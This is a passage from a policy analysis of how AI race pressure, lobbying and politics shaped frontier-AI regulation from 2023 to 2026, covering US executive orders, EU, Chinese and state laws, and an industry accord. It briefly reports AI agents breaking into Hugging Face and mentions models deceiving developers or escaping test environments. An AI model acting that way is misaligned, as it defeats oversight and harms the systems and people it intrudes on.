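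The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI loosened one part of its safety practice just before it tightened others.

By November OpenAI was saying, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing down its releases. To check this, outsiders would need to know each model's original planned release date, which companies rarely reveal. OpenAI did give outsiders more access through a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. Working inside the company lets assessors see whether staff follow a policy, which they couldn't learn from the published text alone.

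Anthropic's record is similar. It dropped its promise to pause in February but kept its ASL-3 protections, and by the end of November it had delayed the next model's training by at least six weeks. So far, the clearest loosening at both companies has been in their promises about future conduct, while their best-documented changes of practice in 2026 made them more careful.

That still leaves the public dependent on each company's continued goodwill. Jackson credits OpenAI for shelving the model but argues that no private company should make such decisions alone, especially since competitors such as Google and Meta have a strong incentive to use the delay to catch up. OpenAI's rivals did not have to wait, and OpenAI could lower its standards again if they got ahead.

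## What moved governments: evidence from 2023 to 2026

Race pressure, lobbying and party politics would each tend to loosen rules, so the loosening of 2025 is not evidence for one explanation over the others. Cases where they would have different effects are more useful. The best documented is a US order on testing frontier models, which President Trump refused to sign in May 2026 but signed twelve days later.

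### The alarm over Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to selected partners. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve head Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks.

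Within weeks, the White House was considering its own AI rule, after a year of attacking such rules. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in late April on plans to vet new models. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said models should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, replied the same day that the administration was not in the business of picking winners and losers.

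The race with China had not eased that spring. Officials changed course because a new model, Mythos, frightened them. In the game between two countries, a higher d (the danger from light rules) similarly favours strict rules. But Mythos may not have been the only cause. One source told Axios that a related plan for testing AI used by government bodies was under way before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026).

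The draft order was much milder than Hassett's remark. Developers could ask whether a model's cyber capabilities made it a "covered frontier model", and if so could give the government access for up to 90 days before other trusted partners got it. Taking part was voluntary, and the text ruled out any licensing scheme. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the draft.

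### From May 20 to June 2

On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to the signing of President Trump's AI order the next afternoon. David Sacks, who had left his post as AI adviser in March, had told officials he would not oppose the order. That night he began warning that a voluntary review could one day become compulsory, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

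On Thursday morning Sacks phoned Trump. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), one official said that Sacks had "derailed it". Trump told reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and that he did not want to do anything to get in the way of that lead.

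Accounts differ on who else lobbied Trump. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. The evidence for Sacks's influence is therefore much stronger than the evidence for Musk's or Zuckerberg's.

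WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, with reviving the order. Executives at several of the largest AI companies also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because models would only get more powerful. Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that industry would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night. He signed it on Tuesday without a ceremony.

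Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found the leaked draft and the final text nearly identical, apart from the shorter window. The table shows both alongside the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding duty to report | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| What the government gets | Test results and security details | The model itself, up to 90 days before other partners | The model itself, up to 30 days before other partners |
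| Risks covered | Biological, cyber and others | Cyber | Cyber |
| Licence to release | Not required | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out |

### What the twelve days show

Trump gave a racing reason for cancelling, and it was not an empty one. Chinese open-weight models trailed the best American ones by about four months on average in 2026. If every American release had waited 90 days, that lead would have shrunk to about one month, while a 30-day wait would have left about three. Sacks made a similar point when he called the change a "game changer" that let labs comply without delaying releases, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). (The calculation exaggerates the cost, since the review was voluntary and would have covered only models with unusual cyber abilities.)

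Nothing about China changed between May 21 and June 2, so pressure from the AI race can explain the shorter window but not why the president changed his mind. The main changes were in who had spoken to him and how much of the industry he thought would go along. Companies had reportedly asked for the window to be cut from 90 days to 14, and they got 30.

Another explanation for the delay is that Trump dislikes regulation, which one of Axios's sources gave as the main reason. That Thursday he was speaking at an Oval Office event about loosening a federal rule on refrigerants, which suggests he favors deregulation even where there is no race with China. But a general dislike of regulation does not explain why he signed the order twelve days later. Voters may have influenced that decision. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to require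 tests, and a poll published on May 22 found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The exact figure deserves some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such tests, commissioned the poll.

The industry was not united against regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with Musk's xAI and Meta, supported the draft. Anthropic was already keeping Mythos from the public and OpenAI was limiting access to its comparable model, GPT-5.5, so a voluntary review would have required little change from either. A competitor that planned to release such a model at once would have had more to lose, and might also have feared that officials would favour the leaders when choosing trusted partners. But a review would have delayed the leaders first, which a company trying to catch up should welcome. Since rivals could have had reasons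 to support or oppose the review, and both Musk and Meta deny that they swayed Trump, rivals' interests are a weak explanation of the cancellation.

The order still increased oversight. Five developers already had agreements to let the Commerce Department test their models, and CSIS doubts, in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, that the order changed much in practice. But it did bring in the intelligence agencies. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered. In a post quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, said he thought the order a mistake but called it a fairly major win for the administration's safety faction and a significant loss for Sacks. The commentary quoting him argues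 that no frontier lab could realistically refuse a voluntary request from the president.

Days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and its restricted consumer version, Fable 5, in early June, the administration ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, complains that weeks later officials had still not explained the restrictions or their removal. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the administration then decided to keep its voluntary review framework secret.

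These interventions went much further than anything Biden's order had allowed, and they applied to the two companies keeping America ahead. That would be surprising if racing always loosened rules. Rivalry between countries may even have contributed, because the government used an export control, and a government that fears a foreign rival has a reason to keep its best models from foreign users. Race pressure can apparently tighten rules on who gets a model while loosening rules on how carefully companies build it.

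### France changes sides in 2023

One large weakness of the American case as a test is that so much depended on a single president. France turned against AI rules without a change of government, and at a time when there was no Trump administration whose lead it could follow.

In the first half of 2022 France chaired the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, and circulated a text for the AI Act that put duties on general-purpose systems. The Council's position of December 2022 kept such duties, but by November 2023 France, still under President Emmanuel Macron, opposed them. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which others build products) regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first with no penalties. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than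 the underlying technology.

In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which made general-purpose models look like a major industry that Europe was missing. Then, in the spring of 2023, three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded Mistral in Paris. It raised €105 million within weeks and quickly became France's best hope of a national champion. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued in public for regulating products rather than models. Cédric O, Macron's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to the company and a shareholder. Both men sat on the committee that advised the French government on generative AI.

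The lobbying explanation fits this case well. A country gained a company that stood to lose from a rule, the company had excellent access to the government, and the government turned against the rule within months. Germany also had its own developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

Macron's position is also consistent with race pressure. In a speech in Toulouse in December 2023, days after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, he warned against regulating things that Europe would then no longer produce. He said that France was level with Britain, which would have no such rules, and that all of Europe was far behind the United States and China. This resembles the game in which a country loosens its rules because it expects a rival to have light ones. Macron may have learned the argument from Mistral, or he may already have believed it. Outside observers could not easily tell which, because a government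 that wants a national champion and a company that wants light rules can reach the same position without persuading each other.

The case counts against only one explanation, party politics, at least in the simple form of a new government that dislikes regulation. It also shows that the pressure did not begin in Washington in 2025. But the pressure did not prevail. The final Act required developers to document general-purpose models and added safety duties for the most capable ones. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in that group. This threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Developers of open-source models, who then included Mistral, got lighter duties unless their models were among the most capable. France dropped its opposition in February 2024.

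### China adds rules while it races

If a race between countries loosens rules on both sides, we would expect China to have loosened its own, because it was behind and its companies were catching up.

Since 2023, China has mostly added to the duties of AI providers and platforms. The Interim Measures of August 2023 introduced security assessments for generative AI services. In March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released R1, four agencies issued measures on labelling AI-generated content. Since September 2025, providers have had to label such content visibly where it might mislead people and embed a hidden label in the file, and platforms have had to check for the labels. In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including a requirement that a person take over when a user threatens suicide. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law,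 in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and computing power, and the same article calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision.

This is good evidence that a government can race and regulate at once. It is weaker evidence about rules on catastrophic risk, because most of these duties concern what the public sees, which the Communist Party would want to control with or without an AI race. None of them is a binding limit on building a dangerously capable model. China's framework for AI safety governance, revised in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI, but it is only guidance.

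The same texts also show signs of race pressure. The April 2023 first draft of the Interim Measures would have required training data and outputs to be true and accurate. The final version calls for effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempts systems that a company develops without offering them to the public. That leaves research, which decides who is ahead, largely outside the rules. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. Beijing seems to have kept the rules it needed for political control and been more lenient where rules might slow its labs.

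Countries further from the frontier took different approaches. Japan's AI promotion act of May 2025 directs companies to cooperate with government measures and lets officials investigate harm and give advice, but it has no fines. A group in the governing party had proposed binding duties for the largest developers in early 2024, but Japan had chosen the lighter course, or at least begun to lean towards it, before the American change of government could have influenced its final decision. Britain's Labour government delayed its promised rules, probably because it hoped for American investment. The same party was still in office, so party politics cannot easily explain the delay. South Korea, which also wants leading AI companies, passed a general AI law in December 2024 with safety duties for the largest models. The law took effect in January 2026, but the government suspended fines for at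 least a year.

Race pressure should be strongest in countries with labs near the frontier. Japan had no lab in the leading group but still wrote a soft law. South Korea was in a fairly similar position and wrote a harder one, so domestic choices matter a great deal.

### Trump on AI risk, September to November 2026

The last case involves a single government. Between September and November 2026, President Trump changed what he said about AI risk several times, although the United States had the same rival and much the same lead throughout.

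On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Musk and Altman publicly agreed. When asked about this in Ireland the next day, Trump acknowledged that some guardrails were needed but named none, and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On September 14 he called the fear that AI would destroy the world a hoax and called himself the "Hoax Buster", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026).

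Xi Jinping visited Washington the following week. Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*). Yet the two governments had just held talks on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). On September 26 Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". Within days he endorsed a voluntary accord among AI companies, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

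In October Trump set up a task force on superintelligence. In early November, just after the midterm elections, he said he did not mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Ten days later he told foreign leaders that AI's bad elements needed careful management but that his government opposed any robust regulation (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same event (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

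Nearly all of these remarks mention China, whether they are dismissive or conciliatory, so competition with China cannot explain why the position changed. Trump's reasoning also doesn't fit the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues. On September 26 he refused to slow down because "we're leading China by a lot", but in those models a large lead allows the leader to take more care. A leader under the race pressure they describe would say that China is too close to permit a pause. Trump may believe that any slowing would lose the lead, or he may be using the lead as a convenient reason to reject rules he does not want.

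No single alternative explains the sequence either. If Trump was courting worried voters, he should have softened before the elections on November 3. The task force fits that explanation, but he said only after the vote that he did not mind guardrails. Lobbying might explain the accord, but in September the heads of three leading companies publicly asked for a slower pace and he refused. Trump's words are also a poor guide to what his officials were doing. By early December the task force had met with six companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

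### How far these cases separate the causes

The four causal patterns fare quite differently across the cases:

| | US testing order | France, 2023 | China | Trump, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure loosens both layers | Fits the shorter window, not the reversal | Fits | Fits the exemption for research, not the added duties | Fits the words, not the changes |
| Weaker rules loosen company safeguards | No sign of it | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
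| Companies loosen the rules | Fits the shorter window, but leading labs backed the order | Fits | Little public evidence | Fits the accord only |
| Something else moves regulation | Fits: fear of Mythos, and one man's dislike of rules | No change of government | Fits: political control | Fits, but does not say what |

The second row is nearly blank because these cases are about governments. The main evidence for the pattern in that row is Anthropic's own statement that it gave up its promise to pause partly because federal rules had not come. In the Mythos case, the influence went the other way, since Anthropic restricted the model before any official asked it to, and its caution helped to alarm the government. Their shared fear was also a common cause, but it tightened both company safeguards and government oversight that spring.

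The cases suggest that race pressure affected how strict a rule governments would accept more than whether they acted at all. Lobbyists and officials still had room to decide the outcome, and they often argued in terms of the race whatever their motives. Racing is therefore hard to rule out as a cause and hard to measure, because people who sincerely feared China and people who only claimed to made the same arguments in public.

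Four cases cannot settle whether lobbying or racing was the main cause. If each case were twice as likely under lobbying as under racing, four independent cases would shift the odds toward lobbying by a factor of 16. But the two American cases involve the same president and many of the same advisers, and if they count as one, the factor is 8. If each case is only 1.2 times as likely under lobbying, which seems more realistic for evidence this ambiguous, all four shift the odds by a factor of only about 2. The cases are also well known because they were dramatic, and quieter decisions may have had other causes.

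Dated drafts and call records could help explain the American order by showing whether Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before he decided, but a larger sample would help more. Researchers could take the AI bills that American state lawmakers filed in 2025 and compare those that would bind frontier labs with those on other matters, such as hiring software, before and after a strong Chinese release like R1. If race pressure is the main cause, frontier bills should pass less often after such a release, while hiring bills should pass about as often as before. If lobbying is the main cause, bills should fail where companies spent most against them, whatever the bills cover. If party politics is the main cause, the outcome should depend on which party holds the legislature. Researchers would have to write down these predictions before counting. To test whether company safeguards and regulation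 weaken from a common cause, they would also need to check whether labs' changes to their safety frameworks cluster around the same releases.

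## Which rules have withstood race pressure, and why

Race pressure has not weakened every rule on AI in the same way, and several limits on frontier labs survived 2025 and 2026. California's law on frontier models took effect in January 2026, Illinois passed a stricter one mid-year, and in August the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Most of these rules require little that the leading labs were not already doing, which helps explain why they lasted.

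### Frontier laws in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed a lighter bill, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Biden's order used the same threshold, but SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their tests for catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model, and regularly report to the state on the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

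SB 53's most important rule legally requires a lab to follow its own framework, which it had previously only promised to do. But the lab can still rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, and did not prevent the change. It may even encourage vague frameworks, since a lab that makes fewer specific promises has fewer it can be fined for breaking.

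New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had already agreed with lawmakers to rewrite it. Her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the final version in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes a law very close to California's:

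| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Size thresholds | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the full duties | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional |
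| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The rewrite removed or weakened some of the New York bill's strongest provisions. It dropped the legislature's ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also lowered the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that an early draft also required outside evaluations, which lawmakers removed after fierce opposition. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

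The remaining penalties are small. A company that only just meets the revenue threshold takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In California, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke deception. Under these rules, OpenAI would probably not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

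Illinois kept the audit duty that the other two states dropped, although its law came after Trump's order. CSIS finds that across the states, the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The laws that passed are therefore limited evidence about race pressure, because a lab has little reason to fight a rule that costs it little, whether it fears its rivals or dislikes the expense.

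New York may soon test whether stricter rules can withstand race pressure. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Hochul raised the possibility of requiring an AI "kill switch", one of the most disputed provisions of SB 1047. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed firms and might limit the computing power that developers use. Unlike a requirement to publish a framework, such a limit could cause a lab to fall behind its competitors.

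### The federal effort against state laws

Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) recounts that Congress had rejected two attempts to override state AI laws by April 2026. The administration then asked for a national standard and named the RAISE Act and Colorado's AI law among the "woke" state laws it wanted to displace. Its campaign had not removed any of the three frontier laws by late October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three are similar enough to become a national standard by default. The campaign may still have discouraged state lawmakers from filing new bills, an effect that is hard to measure.

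Colorado conceded more by delaying its 2024 law on software that helps make important decisions about people, for example in hiring and lending. In August 2025, four months before Trump's order, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Businesses had complained about the cost, and the Democratic governor who signed the law had asked for changes from the beginning. The race for the most capable model explains little of the delay, because the law mainly concerns companies that sell or use decision software.

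### The European Commission's new powers

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

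CSIS finds that the EU rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The harms covered include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, and the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. But the AI Act itself does not require outside evaluations, and enforcement depends on the Commission's willingness to use its powers against American companies, whose government treats foreign regulation as an economic attack.

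Colorado and the EU both delayed their rules on hiring and credit software, while SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models started on schedule. The number of companies affected is a more likely explanation than race pressure. If race pressure were the main cause, the rules on the most capable models should have been delayed first. Rules on hiring and credit software burden thousands of ordinary businesses, which complain to their own legislators. Rules on the most capable models affect a handful of rich companies that already employ people to do most of what the law requires.

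### Preemption in Congress, June to December 2026

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. California's, New York's and Illinois's laws on frontier AI would have become federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

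The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) was stricter than the state laws in some respects. It allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. It also required audits by licensed private organisations. It defined any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt, so OpenAI's July break-in would very likely have qualified.

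Safety groups objected mainly to the override. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. The group ran advertisements against the override in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. A federal law that adds duties today can still weaken regulation later if it blocks states from passing their own rules and Congress fails to update it.

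On July 23 Obernolte and his colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill aims to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That week Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to the Senate, citing the summer's AI incidents. They asked for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

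By December 4, Congress had three serious proposals for frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The three bills would all set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

| | June draft | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
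|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws on model development | Overridden for three years | Stronger ones stay | Stronger ones stay | Stronger ones stay |
| Who checks the models or the developer | Licensed private auditors | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Frameworks and audits | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards |
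| Limit on speed | None | None | None | The regulator could set one |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the common rule in Gan's model. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capability or how much it puts into developing them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. In Gan's model, racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months, so a takeoff that began the day the bill became law would be over by the time most of the rules applied. The commerce secretary could start issuing emergency orders to halt a model much sooner.

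None of these bills is law, and their text shows what their sponsors want more than what Congress will pass. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Obernolte helped lead the first FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined Trahan's revised version. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make hearings and votes easier to get, but any of these bills would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

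### The White House accord

Trump's own answer to the summer's incidents was a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including whether it breaks into other systems;
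- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A White House task force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire their outside auditors, so the public can check at least one promise.

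All four layers depend on the same company. It writes the controls, employs the people who check them, hires the auditor and appoints the board committee. An outside auditor with a reputation to protect might still resist pressure that an employee would not. But if the company decides it has to move faster, that decision could weaken all four layers, and defence in depth is supposed to prevent a single cause from doing that.

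The accord also leaves each lab free to choose its own speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race for this reason. A lab that speeds up still improves its chance of commercial leadership and still bears only part of the added danger. Gan treats the audits as something that could increase safety research, and compares this with other ways of reducing the risk:

| Change from the baseline | Research share of the labs that remain free to choose | Chance of catastrophe |
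|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| Every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% | 75% | 54% |
| One lab slows to the pace of the common rule | 35% | 57% |
| Common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months | None is free to choose | 47% |
| Common rule with no such cap | None is free to choose | 6% |

In the second row, labs spend five times as much of their computing power on safety but also race faster, which cancels part of the benefit. They leave no computing power for customers, who bring in no revenue during the takeoff in Gan's model. No real company would choose that, so the model probably exaggerates how much faster labs would go. Even so, a common rule that delays labs by at most one year reduces the risk more than a fivefold increase in safety research without one. If labs devote the larger share to safety and the common rule has no cap on the delay, the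 risk falls to about 4%.

A single lab that slows to the common rule's pace achieves 27% of the risk reduction the rule would achieve by binding all three labs. Its rivals slow down only partly, and they might not slow down at all. With three labs, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for commercial leadership is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without winning it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so only a large slowdown affects rivals.

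A voluntary promise by all three labs to go slowly would not last either, because each lab would gain by breaking it. At that pace, another month of delay reduces the danger by far less than a racing lab would demand in exchange for waiting. The model does not measure how well audits work, so the accord could still prevent accidents unrelated to speed, such as an agent escaping from a badly built test environment.

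### Statutes and executive orders

A president can cancel an executive order without anyone else's agreement, and Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI after less than 15 months. A statute is harder to undo because several bodies have to agree. The European Commission needed the Parliament and the member states to accept a text before it could postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and the result was a delay with a fixed end, not a repeal.

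This protection has limits, as New York's law shows. Hochul used her power over the bill to bargain for a weaker law, and both chambers passed her changes within three months of her signature. Colorado also postponed its law before it took effect. Statutes seem most likely to be weakened or delayed after they pass but before they take effect, when companies have not yet paid to comply and regulators do not yet rely on the reports.

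### Several jurisdictions

A lab that sells its models across the United States has to follow the laws of every state it operates in, so one state's requirement can still bind the lab when other states decide against it. For example, labs covered by Illinois's law need an outside audit, even though California and New York decided not to require one.

The protection depends on how independent the states are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three states has a 30% chance of repealing its law. If they decide independently, there is a 2.7% chance that all three laws disappear. If there is also a 10% chance that Congress overrides all three at once, the total rises to 12.4%, mostly because of the override. The June draft would have been such an override, and SB 53 has a clause that makes it yield to any federal law that preempts it.

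States also copy each other. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the New York and California laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. This saves companies money, but a gap in one law, such as the narrow definition of an incident, is likely to appear in the other.

### Rules that bind every competitor

A lab doesn't fall behind its rivals by obeying a rule that they must obey too. It may even gain if the rule makes careless competitors do what it already does. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers reported consistently. Anthropic had offered lawmakers a model transparency law in 2025, which CSIS includes in its comparison.

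But SB 1047 would also have applied to every large developer covered by California law, and much of the industry still fought it because companies wanted to avoid its requirements altogether. State laws also constrain foreign labs less. A Chinese developer that gives its weights away might earn too little to meet the $500 million threshold, and California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American office.

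Labs cannot easily fix this among themselves. Gan notes that even the regular meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among competitors to hold back better products would probably raise more of them, so it would be safer for a government to set a common rule on speed.

### Triggers fixed in advance

A trigger, such as a computing threshold, sets in advance when a rule applies, so officials do not have to decide while a rival is catching up and companies are asking for an exception. A developer can also work out before training whether a model will cross a computing threshold. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has lasted well. Trump revoked the order that introduced it, but California, New York and the bipartisan draft of June 2026 all used the same threshold.

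Anthropic's promise to pause also had triggers fixed in advance, but it did not last. The triggers depended on dangerous capabilities, which tests often could not measure clearly, and admitting that a model had reached a trigger would have been expensive. Computing power is much easier to measure but is a weaker indicator of danger. A good trigger would need to be measurable by outsiders and closely related to the harm, and nobody has found one that clearly meets both conditions.

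### Who pays the regulator

Legislators can weaken a law by refusing to fund its enforcement. This is harder when the regulator has its own income. New York's law requires large developers to pay assessments that cover the new office's costs, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. By contrast, SB 53's plan for a public computing cluster takes effect only if California's legislators fund it.

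Fees can also make a regulator dependent on the companies it supervises. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and lenders could change regulators by changing their legal form. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the office in 2007, shortly before the financial crisis. Congress later abolished the office after criticism that it had been too lenient. New York's developers cannot choose their regulator this way, though they could threaten to keep a model out of the state. Even with funding, a regulator needs time to build expertise. Spangler reports that Hochul announced the New York office's first full-time hire in September 2026, a little over three months before the law takes effect.

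### Verification between countries

When governments keep strict rules only if they expect a rival to do the same, inspections can support that expectation. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The inspections ended in 2001, and without them the treaty did not survive long-running suspicion. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019.

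AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites can find a large data centre, but Epoch AI could estimate the computing capacity of the Chinese site at Horinger only very roughly, and a photograph of the roof cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. Labs would also have a reason to cheat. In Gan's model of three equal labs under a common rule, a lab that secretly gained six months would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33% to 44%. The figure is for companies, but a government could face a similar temptation. Inspectors would have to detect cheating early enough for the other side to respond before the lead became decisive.

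### The cost of rules that are hard to change

Whatever protects a rule from race pressure also makes it harder to correct if the rule is bad. AEI argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If a company must publish and follow a framework, it can change its safeguards as the technology changes. But it can also weaken them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, and pressure from rivals could lead a lab to do so.

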